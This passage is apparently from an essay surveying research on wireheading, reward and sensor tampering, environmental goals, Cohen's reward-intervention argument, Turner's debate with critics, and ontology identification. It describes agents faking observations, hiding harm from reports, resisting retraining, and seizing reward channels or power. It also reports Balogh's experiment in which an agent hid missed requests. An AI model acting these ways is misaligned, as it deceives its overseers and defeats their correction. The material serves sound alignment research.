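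Other researchers use the same tools. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) contrasts a reward computed from observations with an intended reward that depends on the hidden state, and derives conditions under which manipulating the measurement is strictly better for the agent than doing the task. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) convert a person's utility over states of the world into a utility over the agent's histories, to measure how far the agent's goal is from the person's. They average over possible states using the true probabilities, while Hibbard's agent has only its model's probabilities. Where these differ, the agent can misjudge what the person would want.

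### When the agent can never find out

The two goals can still differ even though their scores are equal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a forum post, discusses goals whose success the agent may never observe. In its example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, but may never see the result. The post shows that replacing the real reward with Alice's expectation of it preserves expected utility but not regret, which is how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true environment from the start.

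Suppose a machine presses one of two buttons each day. Only one of them, always the same one, adds a diamond to a sealed vault, and nothing the machine can observe will ever reveal which. It therefore estimates that pressing either button adds half a diamond on average. An agent that knew the right button would add a whole diamond every day, so if the machine's goal is to add diamonds, its expected regret is half a diamond a day, forever. If its goal is to maximize its own estimate, it has no regret, because even perfect knowledge of what it was going to observe would leave the estimate at one half. The machine would act the same way under either goal, but pressing the wrong button is a failure only under the goal about diamonds.

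No agent can learn to do well at a task like that, so the post restricts rewards to those that the agent could estimate by some experiment, even if the experiment sacrifices some reward. Its example is a paperclip maximizer that works levers on the outside of a box to shape scrap metal inside. Opening a shutter lets the agent see its work but also makes the machinery flail and ruin the paperclips. The agent should open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep it closed. Its goal is about paperclips that it mostly can't see but could always check by experiment.

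### What a clear view is worth

Hibbard attributes the agents' good behavior to their need to "sharpen the probabilities" in their estimates. This suits forecasters, who score higher the more certain they are, but it is less clear why an agent guarding a diamond should want certainty. By the law of total expectation, looking at the diamond cannot by itself raise the agent's expected probability that the diamond is there, because the possible increases and decreases cancel out on average.

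The machine guarding the diamond benefits from a clear camera because it can act on what it sees. Suppose a thief comes with probability 0.5, and the machine must leave the door open for its owners at all other times. If it sees the thief, it closes the door in time 80% of the time. A machine with a clear camera keeps the diamond with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. A machine with a photograph over its lens doesn't know when to close the door, so it keeps the diamond with probability 0.5. The value of being able to see is the difference, which here is 0.4.

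If the door were jammed open, the camera would be useless and both machines would keep the diamond with probability 0.5. A machine with a goal about the diamond would then have no reason to prefer a clear lens to a taped one. More generally, Kaelbling et al. explain that an agent unsure of the state cannot choose its actions very well, so it tends to earn less reward, and that it should gather information only when the improvement is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it. So an agent with a world-state goal will usually protect its sensors, but it may be right to cover them, as the paperclip maximizer is when it closes the shutter.

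### Altered memories and mistaken models

In Hibbard's mathematics, the history is always true, but a physical machine might be able to edit its memory. Suppose it tapes up the photograph, erases the record of having done so and writes "guarded the room" instead. When it later reads its records, it will be certain that the diamond is there, although the real probability is 0.5. The derivation no longer applies, because the machine bases its later estimate on a false history that it treats as true.

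As with rewriting the scorer, a machine has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs only if it predicts what its future self will calculate. In an earlier version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues argue that their belief-based agents would have no such incentive, because these agents choose actions using their current beliefs about future states. A designer would have to replace the predicted states with predicted "mental states" to create one.

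Changes to the model cause a different problem. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the numbers in a fixed order would then reward the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent its retraining, just as an agent may avoid corrections to its reward function. For both problems, Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans without anticipating such changes. Hibbard describes a similar conflict in which designers want the agent to improve its model, and with it the utility function, but the agent may calculate that stopping the improvements would best satisfy its present, less accurate utility function.

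A model can also be wrong from the beginning. Suppose that the machine has often taped up the photograph and has never taken it down. Every image it has received fits both the theory that the photograph fools the camera and the theory that photographs keep diamonds safe. If the machine gives the mistaken theory a probability $w$, it expects taping to keep the diamond with probability $w + 0.5(1 - w)$. This exceeds 0.9 once $w$ is greater than 0.8, and a machine whose goal really is to keep the diamond will then cover its lens. Hibbard's agent would make the mistake sooner, because it uses only its most probable model. With just these two theories to choose from, it would start taping once the probability of the wrong one passed 0.5.

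An agent can correct this mistake by removing the photograph and looking. Hibbard's agents learned the difference between a sensor and the variable behind it in the same way, by turning off their switches. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to parts of its camera lens, and a fifth picture makes them all fall off. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps the agent predict its future observations, because it may see them again. If nothing could uncover the lens, tracking the diamonds would not improve its predictions, so training on prediction alone would not favor a model that represents them. A designer might then find nothing in the model with which to define the goal.

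Even when the model represents the diamonds, the reward function has to decode that representation correctly. Otherwise the agent may find belief states that the reward function wrongly scores as success.

### A utility on states that favors delusion

One might hope that an agent is safe as long as its utility depends on the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample. They split the state $s$ into an inner state and a function $d_s$, which describes what the agent's sensor does to the reward before the agent receives it. With a working sensor, $d_s$ leaves the reward alone. With a rigged sensor, $d_s$ might turn every reward into 1. Now let $u'(s)$ be 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if it is not, and give the agent the utility

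$$u(s) = d_s(u'(s)).$$

This utility is a function of the state of the world, and the agent may apply it with a perfect model and be completely honest about what it has done. But the utility is 1 in every state where the sensor is stuck at 1, whether or not there is a diamond, so the agent will rig its sensor to reach such a state.

Sensors are part of the world, so a goal about what a sensor reports can always be written as a goal about the world's state. The diamond is safe only if the utility also ignores the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that if utility depends only on the inner state, tampering with the sensor cannot raise it. They also prove an approximate version. If changing the sensor alone can alter utility by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$, then that is the most the agent can gain from it. In the diamond example, the photograph would need a bonus of more than 0.4 to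 beat guarding. (Hibbard told them that model-based utility functions are different in spirit from these, though they think a similar argument works for both.)

Someone still has to specify which parts of a learned model represent the diamond and which represent the sensor. In the earlier version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that there may be no clear boundary between the two, either in the world or in the model. For goals such as making people happy, designers may be unable to write the utility function at all.

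Everitt and Hutter therefore consider an agent that treats reward as evidence about which utility function is correct. This gives the agent another way to cheat. In their chess example, the agent can lose the game or stay in a neutral position. It assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth $-1$ and a 1/3 probability to losing being worth $+1$. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent lost on purpose and rigged its sensor to report a reward of 1, it would become certain that losing is good, because only that theory fits a reward of 1 in a lost position. So it gives this plan a score of 1.

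Everitt and Hutter solve this by forbidding any action after which the agent predicts different rewards from those its beliefs about utility imply. Those beliefs imply a 1/3 chance of a reward of 1 in a lost position, but rigging the sensor makes that reward certain, so the agent may not rig it. Under this constraint, the agent cannot expect its action to shift its beliefs about utility in any particular direction, which is the law of total expectation applied to values. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk is evidence that there is some, but deciding to look is not, unless the person holds a picture of milk in front of their eyes. The agent must now judge losing by its original beliefs, which make it worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1) + \frac{1}{3}(1) = -\frac{1}{3}$, so it prefers the neutral position.

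Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with five inner states and four kinds of sensor. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose the sensor that reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only the honest sensor. But the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Designers would also have to give the agent initial beliefs about utility that agree with its predictions of reward whenever the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that robustly.

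## The apricot and the reward button: can training single out the world and not the signal?

Designers who cannot write down which part of a learned model represents the diamond could try to teach the machine by example. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with a machine that must put one apricot on a plate. The machine watches the room through a video camera. Whenever a person sees an apricot on the plate, they press a button that sends the machine a reward. As long as the reward comes exactly when an apricot is there, learning to get the reward is equivalent to learning to deliver apricots.

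The machine can get the reward without providing real apricots by making fakes that fool the person, taking control of the button, changing how the button affects the signal it receives, or feeding the reward directly into its own input. Guarding the button and the wiring might stop the last three, but it wouldn't stop the first, which only requires the machine to make convincing fakes.

Hibbard's designers wrote the utility function themselves. Designers who train a machine supply only examples and rewards, from which it could learn a goal about the world or one about its observations. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a teacher who shows a machine strawberries through a webcam. The teacher wants it to value the strawberries that caused the pixels, but it may learn to value the pixels themselves and later hold a picture up to the webcam. The article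 proposes a test for any solution to this problem. The machine must have a causal model of its surroundings, be able to learn concepts about anything in that model, including raw pixels, and be able to fool its own senses. It passes if it still pursues only real strawberries. The last two conditions are needed because a machine that could not represent the wrong goal, or could not act on it, would pass automatically.

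### A training phase in which the machine cannot cheat

Arbital also turns the apricot into a toy problem. Latent variables $E_{1,t}, \ldots, E_{n,t}$ describe the environment at time $t$, and the first of them records whether there is an apricot on the plate. The machine receives a complicated percept $S_t$, which plays the part of the camera image, and a simple reward $R_t$. It outputs an action $A_t$. During training, the designers restrict the action to a narrow range, for example by clipping each of its numbers to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range the machine can change only the first $m$ variables. The others stay at zero, and while they do, the reward is accurate:

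$$E_{m+1,t} = \cdots = E_{n,t} = 0 \;\implies\; R_t = E_{1,t}.$$

The designers later lift the restriction. Some non-zero values of the remaining variables now produce reward without an apricot, and the machine can reach them more easily than it can deliver apricots.

Suppose a robot arm runs at half power in training and is too weak to push the reward button. It gets an apricot onto the plate in 80% of its attempts. A machine that aims to get apricots onto the plate and a machine that aims at reward both score 0.8, so they look the same in the training record. At full power, the arm can push the button every time. The first machine uses the extra power to drop fewer apricots, while the second pushes the button and scores 1. Arbital predicts that ordinary training methods will produce the second kind of behavior.

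A solution has to make the machine better at delivering apricots as its range of action grows, which rules out freezing it after training. The machine must also, at some point, be able to interfere with its own camera. If some part of the image always matched $E_1$ whatever the machine did, a machine aiming at that part would pass. Its success would then depend on a link that a more capable machine could break.

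### Finding the cause or learning not to tamper

The first of Arbital's two approaches treats the apricot as a hidden cause of the machine's data. Statisticians have well-developed methods for reasoning about hidden causes, at least when the environment is structured as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows for direct influence. An algorithm would have to pick out $E_1$ while the machine is passive, and then produce a machine that keeps aiming at $E_1$ once it can break the link between $E_1$ and its senses.

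This specifies what the algorithm should do, but not how. Several hidden causes lie between the apricot and the reward, including the light reaching the person's eyes, the person's belief and the finger on the button. In passive data, they all vary together. If the person occasionally makes a mistake, the finger predicts the reward better than the apricot does, so an algorithm that looks for the best predictor will choose the finger.

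The second approach trains the machine not to tamper. The designers repeatedly widen its range of actions, each time adding an easier way to get reward without an apricot. At first, the machine receives an extra signal, $Q$, that indicates when it has obtained reward this way. Then the designers switch $Q$ off and keep widening the range, hoping that the machine has learned to avoid tampering in general. The lesson has to be general because $Q$ is another channel that a sufficiently capable machine could tamper with.

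In a signed remark, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky judges this approach much closer to something one could try in practice, but ad hoc. It might teach the machine only to avoid one kind of interference that the machine itself causes. Yudkowsky would be more hopeful that a machine that had identified the cause would keep delivering apricots if a stranger started tampering with the button. In the most optimistic case, the second approach would lead to the first, because a machine might learn to identify causes in order to pass the training.

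### Comparing the world with a known success

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this the problem of "generalizable environmental goals". In its example, trainers want a machine to put food in a room. They place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the food as good, or have someone press a button when there is food. This training also fits the goal of producing an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. Adding sensors makes deception harder, but the machine would still have a reason to fool all of them at once.

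They suggest starting with a machine that has already learned a model of the world. The trainers put a real sandwich in the room and note which state, $G$, the machine thinks the world is in. A function $\varphi$ then reduces each state $S$ to a short list of numbers, and the machine's utility is higher the closer those numbers are to the ones for $G$:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2.$$

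Whether this works depends on $\varphi$. Suppose that state A contains a real sandwich, while state B contains a printed picture in front of the camera, a rock on the scale and a person who has fallen for the trick. The two states produce the same observations now but different ones later, because if the machine moved its camera, it would see that the picture was flat. So if training selects $\varphi$ to make future observations easy to predict, $\varphi$ will plausibly separate A from B.

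This fails if the machine enters a delusion box (state C), where it has unplugged its real sensors and connected itself to a simulation that responds to every action as a real sandwich would. The future observations are the same as in A, so $\varphi$ may give both states the same numbers. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider the state one step before C. The machine could still have backed out then and seen that there was no sandwich, so $\varphi$ should put that earlier state far from A. If designers also require $\varphi$ to change slowly over time, C has to be close to the earlier state, and therefore far from A.

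But this protection weakens with each step. Suppose the earlier state is at a distance of 10 from A and $\varphi$ can move by at most 1 per step. Then C is at least 9 from A, but after ten steps in the simulation the limit allows a distance of zero. A stricter limit would also hinder the machine when it really makes a sandwich, because $\varphi$ then has to move from "no sandwich" to "sandwich". Taylor and colleagues suggest exploring the idea and leave its formal development to future work.

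### Why labels cannot rule out the labeler

Trainers could also teach the goal with labels. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers a machine that first learns to predict the world and then trains a separate classifier on the states of its model, using examples people have labeled as successful or unsuccessful bridge-building. This ought to help with tricks that no example covered. For instance, the classifier would reject a plan to play a video of a bridge because, in the model, nobody builds a bridge.

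However, somebody has to label the examples. The hypothesis that "bridge" means "whatever the labelers recorded as a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as the meaning the trainers intended. Labeling a video as a failure can rule out "looks like a bridge on camera", but not the hypothesis about the labelers, because it predicts that label too.

One can see the problem in Bayes's rule. Let $W$ be the intended hypothesis about the world and $L$ the hypothesis about the labels. After training,

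$$\frac{P(W \mid \text{labels})}{P(L \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(W)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid W)}{P(\text{labels} \mid L)}.$$

If $L$ predicts every label with certainty, the last fraction can never be greater than 1. With perfect labels it equals 1, so the machine's preference between the hypotheses depends entirely on how plausible each was beforehand. $W$ may well start ahead, because $L$ has to describe the labeling process. But suppose that 10 labels out of 1,000 are wrong, that $L$ predicts these as well, and that $W$ has to treat them as random errors with a 1% chance each. $L$ then gains about 81 bits. Under Hibbard's length-based prior, $L$ could be 80 bits longer than $W$ and still win. ($L$ needs an account of why the labelers went wrong, which makes it longer, so a handful of inexplicable slips would not have this effect.)

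Demski's "hard problem of wireheading" has the same structure. In it, an agent manipulates the people whose preferences it is meant to satisfy. A machine that has learned $L$ can model the world accurately and still have a goal about the wrong part of it.

Demski tentatively suggests getting feedback on hypotheses as well as on examples. People could classify made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody labels it. Under the intended hypothesis, this is a bridge, but under the hypothesis about recorded training examples, it isn't. This feedback may not rule out the broader hypothesis that a bridge is whatever the people giving feedback would approve of, since that fits their answers about imaginary worlds too. Demski also points out that the machine would have to explain its learned model in terms people can understand, which is a large problem in itself.

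### An agent that tests what its reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have reason to test the signal hypothesis, which so far has been something a machine might happen to learn. They analyze an idealized agent that must infer its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

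Cohen defends the argument at length in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The essay's running example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its reward as the number on the box (the distal hypothesis) or as the number in front of the camera (the proximal hypothesis). Both hypotheses fit all the data as long as nothing gets between the box and the camera.

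The agent can test the distal hypothesis against the proximal one by writing 1 on a piece of paper and holding it up to the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent will receive 1, because the equipment sets the reward to whatever number the camera reads. The test can therefore only favor the proximal hypothesis, and an agent that wants to maximize its reward will then keep the paper in front of the camera.

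Such a test can be worthwhile even for an agent that considers the proximal hypothesis unlikely. Suppose that the agent gives it a probability of $p$, plans $N$ steps ahead and earns an average of $\bar r$ by working honestly. Holding up the paper takes one step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the paper there and gain $1 - \bar r$ on each of the $N$ steps. If it is false, the agent loses at most one step's earnings, $\bar r$, and goes back to work. So the test pays if $pN(1-\bar r) > (1-p)\bar r$, or

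$$p > \frac{\bar r}{\bar r + N(1-\bar r)}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.9$ and a horizon of 1,000 steps, any probability above 0.9% is enough to justify experimenting. With a horizon of one step, the probability would have to exceed 90%, so an agent that cares only about the immediate future has much less reason to experiment.

Cohen's essay goes through six assumptions behind the argument. The right-hand column gives cases, mostly from the essay, in which each might fail.

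| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does | An agent that tries to win at chess and never asks where its reward comes from |
| 2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | An agent built to be pessimistic, or one that stays close to imitating people |
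| 3. It probably has no large built-in bias toward the distal hypothesis | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap according to both | An agent with a short planning horizon |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task is over |
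| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win | People who stay ahead of the agent in controlling resources |

Assumptions 5 and 6 support Cohen's larger conclusion that such an agent would overpower people to secure its reward and eventually kill everyone. They matter less for the question of what the agent's goal is about, because an agent too weak to seize the camera could still have a goal about what the camera sees.

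Assumption 3 matters a great deal, because if the evidence can never favor the distal hypothesis, only a prior bias can. Cohen accepts that an agent confined to chess might have such a bias, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much shorter theory than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records who won. But for an agent that already models the real world, the second theory adds little to that model. Cohen thinks an agent that dismissed it out of hand would probably dismiss other reasonable ideas too, and be less competent as a result. Designers could try to instill this one bias without making the agent generally dogmatic, but they would first have to find the distal hypothesis in its model, which returns them to the original problem.

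Assumption 1 implicitly includes the premise that the agent is trying to find out where reward comes from so that it can get more. Cohen treats doubts about this premise as objections to assumption 1, and gives only a 10% chance that the assumption fails for at least 5% of very advanced agents. For assumption 3, Cohen gives a 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% of them and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. These estimates are deliberately optimistic. They are also one person's judgment, and a reader who rejects the premise about reward will learn little from them.

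The essay also acknowledges that its argument needs a further assumption, that the agent can test the two hypotheses. Suppose that an agent stops receiving rewards and knows it, but still tries to maximize the reward it would have received. No observation can now distinguish the hypotheses, so the agent has no reason to experiment. According to Cohen, it should maximize the average of the rewards the two hypotheses predict, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. In the magic-box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera, protect it, and also work to raise the number on the box. Its goal would be partly about the world and partly about the signal, and a sufficiently capable agent could come close to achieving both.

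### Does training produce an agent that seeks reward?

As described earlier, Turner holds that reward shapes how a network makes decisions without automatically becoming its goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce such agents, because training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies the reward. If the agent gets a reward for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

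Turner also asks why a robot that gets rewards for putting away trash in a blue room should start thinking about reward any more than about blue walls. One important difference is that trainers can break the link between blue walls and reward by moving the robot to a green room and rewarding it there, but they can't reward it without the reward arriving. So Demski's point about labels also applies here, and rewards alone cannot train a network out of aiming at reward. That doesn't mean they will train a network to aim at reward. Two policies that take the same actions throughout training earn the same reward, and which of them the network learns depends on what it already represents and what is easy for it to learn.

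For this reason Turner thinks the order of training matters. Trainers should keep the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing it would do. By then, training has strengthened its trash-handling, and the robot can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away, so it leaves the button alone. Turner compares withholding the button to keeping cocaine out of a child's crib. Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that they do not apply here, because a real robot that explored as thoroughly as they require would soon destroy itself.

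Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disagreed in the comments. Policies that choose whatever they expect to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than policies that try to complete the task, so Christiano expects training to favor them over time. A policy aimed at the task could compete only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an "extremely strong condition". For example, if the person at the button sometimes overlooks an apricot in poor light and sometimes rewards a peach, a machine that predicts the person's choices will get slightly more reward than one that just delivers apricots.

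Another AI safety researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended a version of Turner's story. In the first few examples, finishing the task and getting the reward go together, so an agent might come to want either or both. If it mostly wants to finish the task and already understands its own situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the only large gap between reward and task appears when the agent seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if there are small gaps everywhere, as there usually are when people do the grading.

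The commenters also disagreed about the mechanism. Wei Dai imagined a curious agent that receives its reward as an input and wonders whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent decides not to, training could nudge it toward the opposite answer, because that answer would bring more reward. Quintin Pope replied that the training algorithm can't look ahead like this. If the agent never acts on the other answer, it never gets the extra reward that would reinforce it. Much therefore depends on whether an agent ever tries pursuing reward during training, and imperfect grading will give it many small opportunities to do so.

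### Cohen's replies

Cohen's essay answers Turner's view with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must use its early rewards in each new game to work out what produces reward, and then do that. Cohen describes this as deliberately optimizing reward, and sees no way to succeed at such tasks without it. He argues that an agent that discovered this strategy in games would consider it in other settings and find that it worked there too.

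Reward shapes human brains, yet most people do not try to maximize it. Turner takes this as a sign that trained agents might not either. Cohen also rejects this comparison, replying that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Sexual attraction, for instance, appears before any sexual experience could have reinforced it, so it must be at least partly innate. Christiano likewise thought the human case was weak evidence, because so much besides reinforcement learning goes on in a brain.

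This second reply removes some of Turner's evidence but does not show what artificial learners will do. The video games show that a capable agent must reason about where reward comes from, at least when it is new to a task, but not that it would edit the score if it could. A player can read the score to find out what counts as winning and have no interest in a score obtained by hacking the console. Unless hacking is possible, this player makes the same moves as one who cares only about the score. If hacking is possible during training, the one who hacks will get more reward.

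### Training on the recipient's state

Trainers might avoid the problem if they could base training on the state of the world instead of a report about it. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tries this in a small simulated world. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like maternal instincts toward people. In Balogh's world, a few people sometimes get thirsty and ask for water. A learning agent has to serve each request within two steps, but it can also earn reward from a task of its own. If the water is poisoned, the agent should replace it before serving it.

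The agent has a separate measure of how acceptable each action is. A supervising network trains this measure, then leaves the agent on its own. The designers fix the grades in advance: 1 for relieving someone's thirst or doing no harm, 0.2 for missing a deadline and 0 for poisoning someone. A veto restricts the agent to actions with a value of at least 0.5, or to the highest-valued ones if none reaches 0.5. Among these, the agent chooses the action that brings it the most reward.

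Balogh then works out how much of the training can come from an unreliable source. Let $\ell$ be the correct grade and $\lambda$ the grade that the other source gives, and suppose that the other source supplies a fraction $f$ of the training signal. The learned value settles at $(1-f)\ell + f\lambda$. A harmful action gets past the veto once this reaches 0.5, which happens when

$$f \ge \frac{0.5 - \ell}{\lambda - \ell}.$$

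A source that always reports that everything is fine has $\lambda = 1$. The measure then rules out missed deadlines up to a share of just under 3/8, and poisoning up to just under 1/2. Trained networks matched these thresholds to within 0.003. In a separate test with the supervisor gone, the safeguard lasted all 1,500 updates at a share of 0.35 but failed after 27 updates at 0.40.

These limits follow from the grades the designers chose. If they had given a missed deadline 0.4 instead of 0.2, the tolerated share would have been 1/6. Balogh also warns that $f$ is not the share of training data that looks harmful, because other research has found that a network can pick up a trait from another network's outputs even when those outputs have no visible connection to the trait.

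The most relevant experiment gives the agent a new action that hides what happened. In one version, the report always shows that all is well. In the other, the waiting person disappears from view and nobody records the missed deadline. An agent whose measure was learned from reports used the hiding action on almost every step. In the first version, it caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reported harm was zero. An agent whose measure was based on the recipient's state stayed at the unavoidable level of 0.012, although nobody had specifically forbidden it to hide.

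Balogh expected a measure learned before hiding became available to hold up better, but the order of training made no difference. This is only weak evidence against Turner's advice about the button, because Turner's robot foresees how pressing the button would change it and decides not to, whereas Balogh's report-based measure moves toward whatever label it is given.

The state-based agent's good result relies on a lot of help. In terms of the toy problem, the designers have told the agent which variable is $E_1$. In this trial the agent's measure was a table, not a trained network, and the agent computed it using a supplied model of the ordinary actions. The mathematical guarantees require a correct model of what each action can lead to, a list of harms written by people, and a veto and update rule that the agent cannot alter. They also require a complete description of the situations that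 can arise, which Balogh reduces to 27 roles. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, or limited the supply, these roles grouped together situations that call for different actions, and the measure permitted some harmful actions.

The measure also depends on observation. It catches an agent that hides requests because the designers' list counts a request that vanishes without relief as a missed deadline. Balogh acknowledges that it would not catch an agent that could fake the relief, as the machine does when it puts a fake apricot on the plate. Balogh suggests that the recipient's thanks would then have to serve as the evidence. But thanks are a signal too, and people may thank a machine for water that they wrongly believe is clean.

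## The diamond maximizer: keeping a goal when the model of physics changes

Even if training succeeds and a machine aims at diamonds as its model represents them, it could lose that goal by learning more physics. To study problems like this, Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if run on an unimaginably powerful computer.

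### A goal with a chemical definition

Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a short definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The program's score is this amount added up over time. If the program went wrong, there would be much less reason to suspect a poor description of the goal than with a program for making people happy.

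With unlimited computing power, the program can consider every hypothesis and every plan. Yudkowsky also describes an easier version in which the computer stands outside ordinary physics and no other agent predicts what it will do. The main remaining difficulty is then probably the *ontology identification problem*. An agent's ontology is the set of things that exist in its model, such as atoms or fields. The problem is how to define a goal in terms of these things when the designers don't know what they will be.

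Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of from not knowing how the machine's model represents them. Designers might face the first problem because protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something else. The second could remain even if they knew physics perfectly. AIXI is an extreme case of the second problem because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its sensor readings. Designers know that such a program's output represents the next camera image, but they have no general way to find what represents diamonds in its inner workings. Giving AIXI the goal of producing camera images of diamonds instead would encourage it to fake the images.

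### An agent that believes only in atoms

Designers can avoid this by allowing only hypotheses they know how to interpret. In Arbital's example, the designers understand chemistry but have never heard of nuclear physics. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers every possible universe made of indivisible atoms. In each one, a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The designers can run this count on any future the agent simulates. They also give the agent a rule for predicting its camera image from the simulated light that reaches the camera.

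The agent then sees the results of experiments on nuclei and quantum effects, and its goal comes loose in stages:

1. The results contradict every simple universe of atoms.
2. The agent cannot adopt quantum theory, because all its hypotheses are about universes made of basic atoms.
3. A computer made of atoms could simulate quantum physics, though. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer of this kind is running such a simulation and controlling what the camera shows.
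4. If so, the diamonds in front of the camera are only data in the simulation. They contain no type-6 objects, so the agent stops counting them.
5. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the supposed computer.

Arbital does not predict what the agent would do next. The agent's goal no longer concerns any diamond that exists, even though nobody has tampered with the camera, the agent predicts the camera's images well, and the utility function is the one the designers wrote.

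Adding quantum theory to the list of hypotheses would not be enough. Suppose the agent gives quantum theory a probability of 99.9% and the giant computer 0.1%. The utility function finds no type-6 objects in a quantum universe, so it assigns zero to everything that could happen there. A plan's expected utility is then $0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times D$, where $D$ is the expected amount of diamond outside the computer, and the agent ranks its plans by $D$ exactly as before. If the agent ruled out the computer completely, every plan would score zero and it would have no basis for choosing between them.

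### Deciding what counts as carbon

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and count those. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and reported no known candidate formula for it. One suggestion is to describe carbon's structure and have a program search each new model for whatever fits, much as Hibbard's software looks for a match to a specification. The description might be six things of one kind near six of a second and six of a third, with bonds to four similar groups.

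That fits carbon-12, which has six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, but not carbon-14, which has two more neutrons, even though Yudkowsky's definition includes it. The old model had no neutrons, so the old goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts of a human mind but not others. Moving a goal to a new model can therefore require new decisions about what is valuable.

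The agent could ask its programmers to decide, but if its instructions describe programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms, it will no longer be able to identify them either. The problem can also arise long before any new physics, since an agent may well find a more efficient way of representing diamonds.

A commenter under the article objected that the diamond example creates much of the problem because it encourages designers to write the goal directly into a model. An agent that had learned from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This is a good reason not to write goals by hand, but the method helps only if it picks out actual programmers or diamonds rather than images of them, and the teachers with the webcam and the button could not guarantee that. The commenter also granted that there is "some real problem"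 in getting agents to care about the real world.

### Matching the states of two models

The first person to define the problem, according to a philosophy thesis by Pärnpuu (2016), *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, was Peter de Blanc. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, also proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method looks for a translation $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and another, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, such that

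$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1,$$

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. In words, the agent should be able to translate its situation into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The same has to hold in the other direction. Each translation can spread a state over several others, and a program adjusts both to make the total mismatch small. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into.

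De Blanc's example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The last column below shows de Blanc's translation of a different goal, standing in the third of the original four cells.

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
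|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
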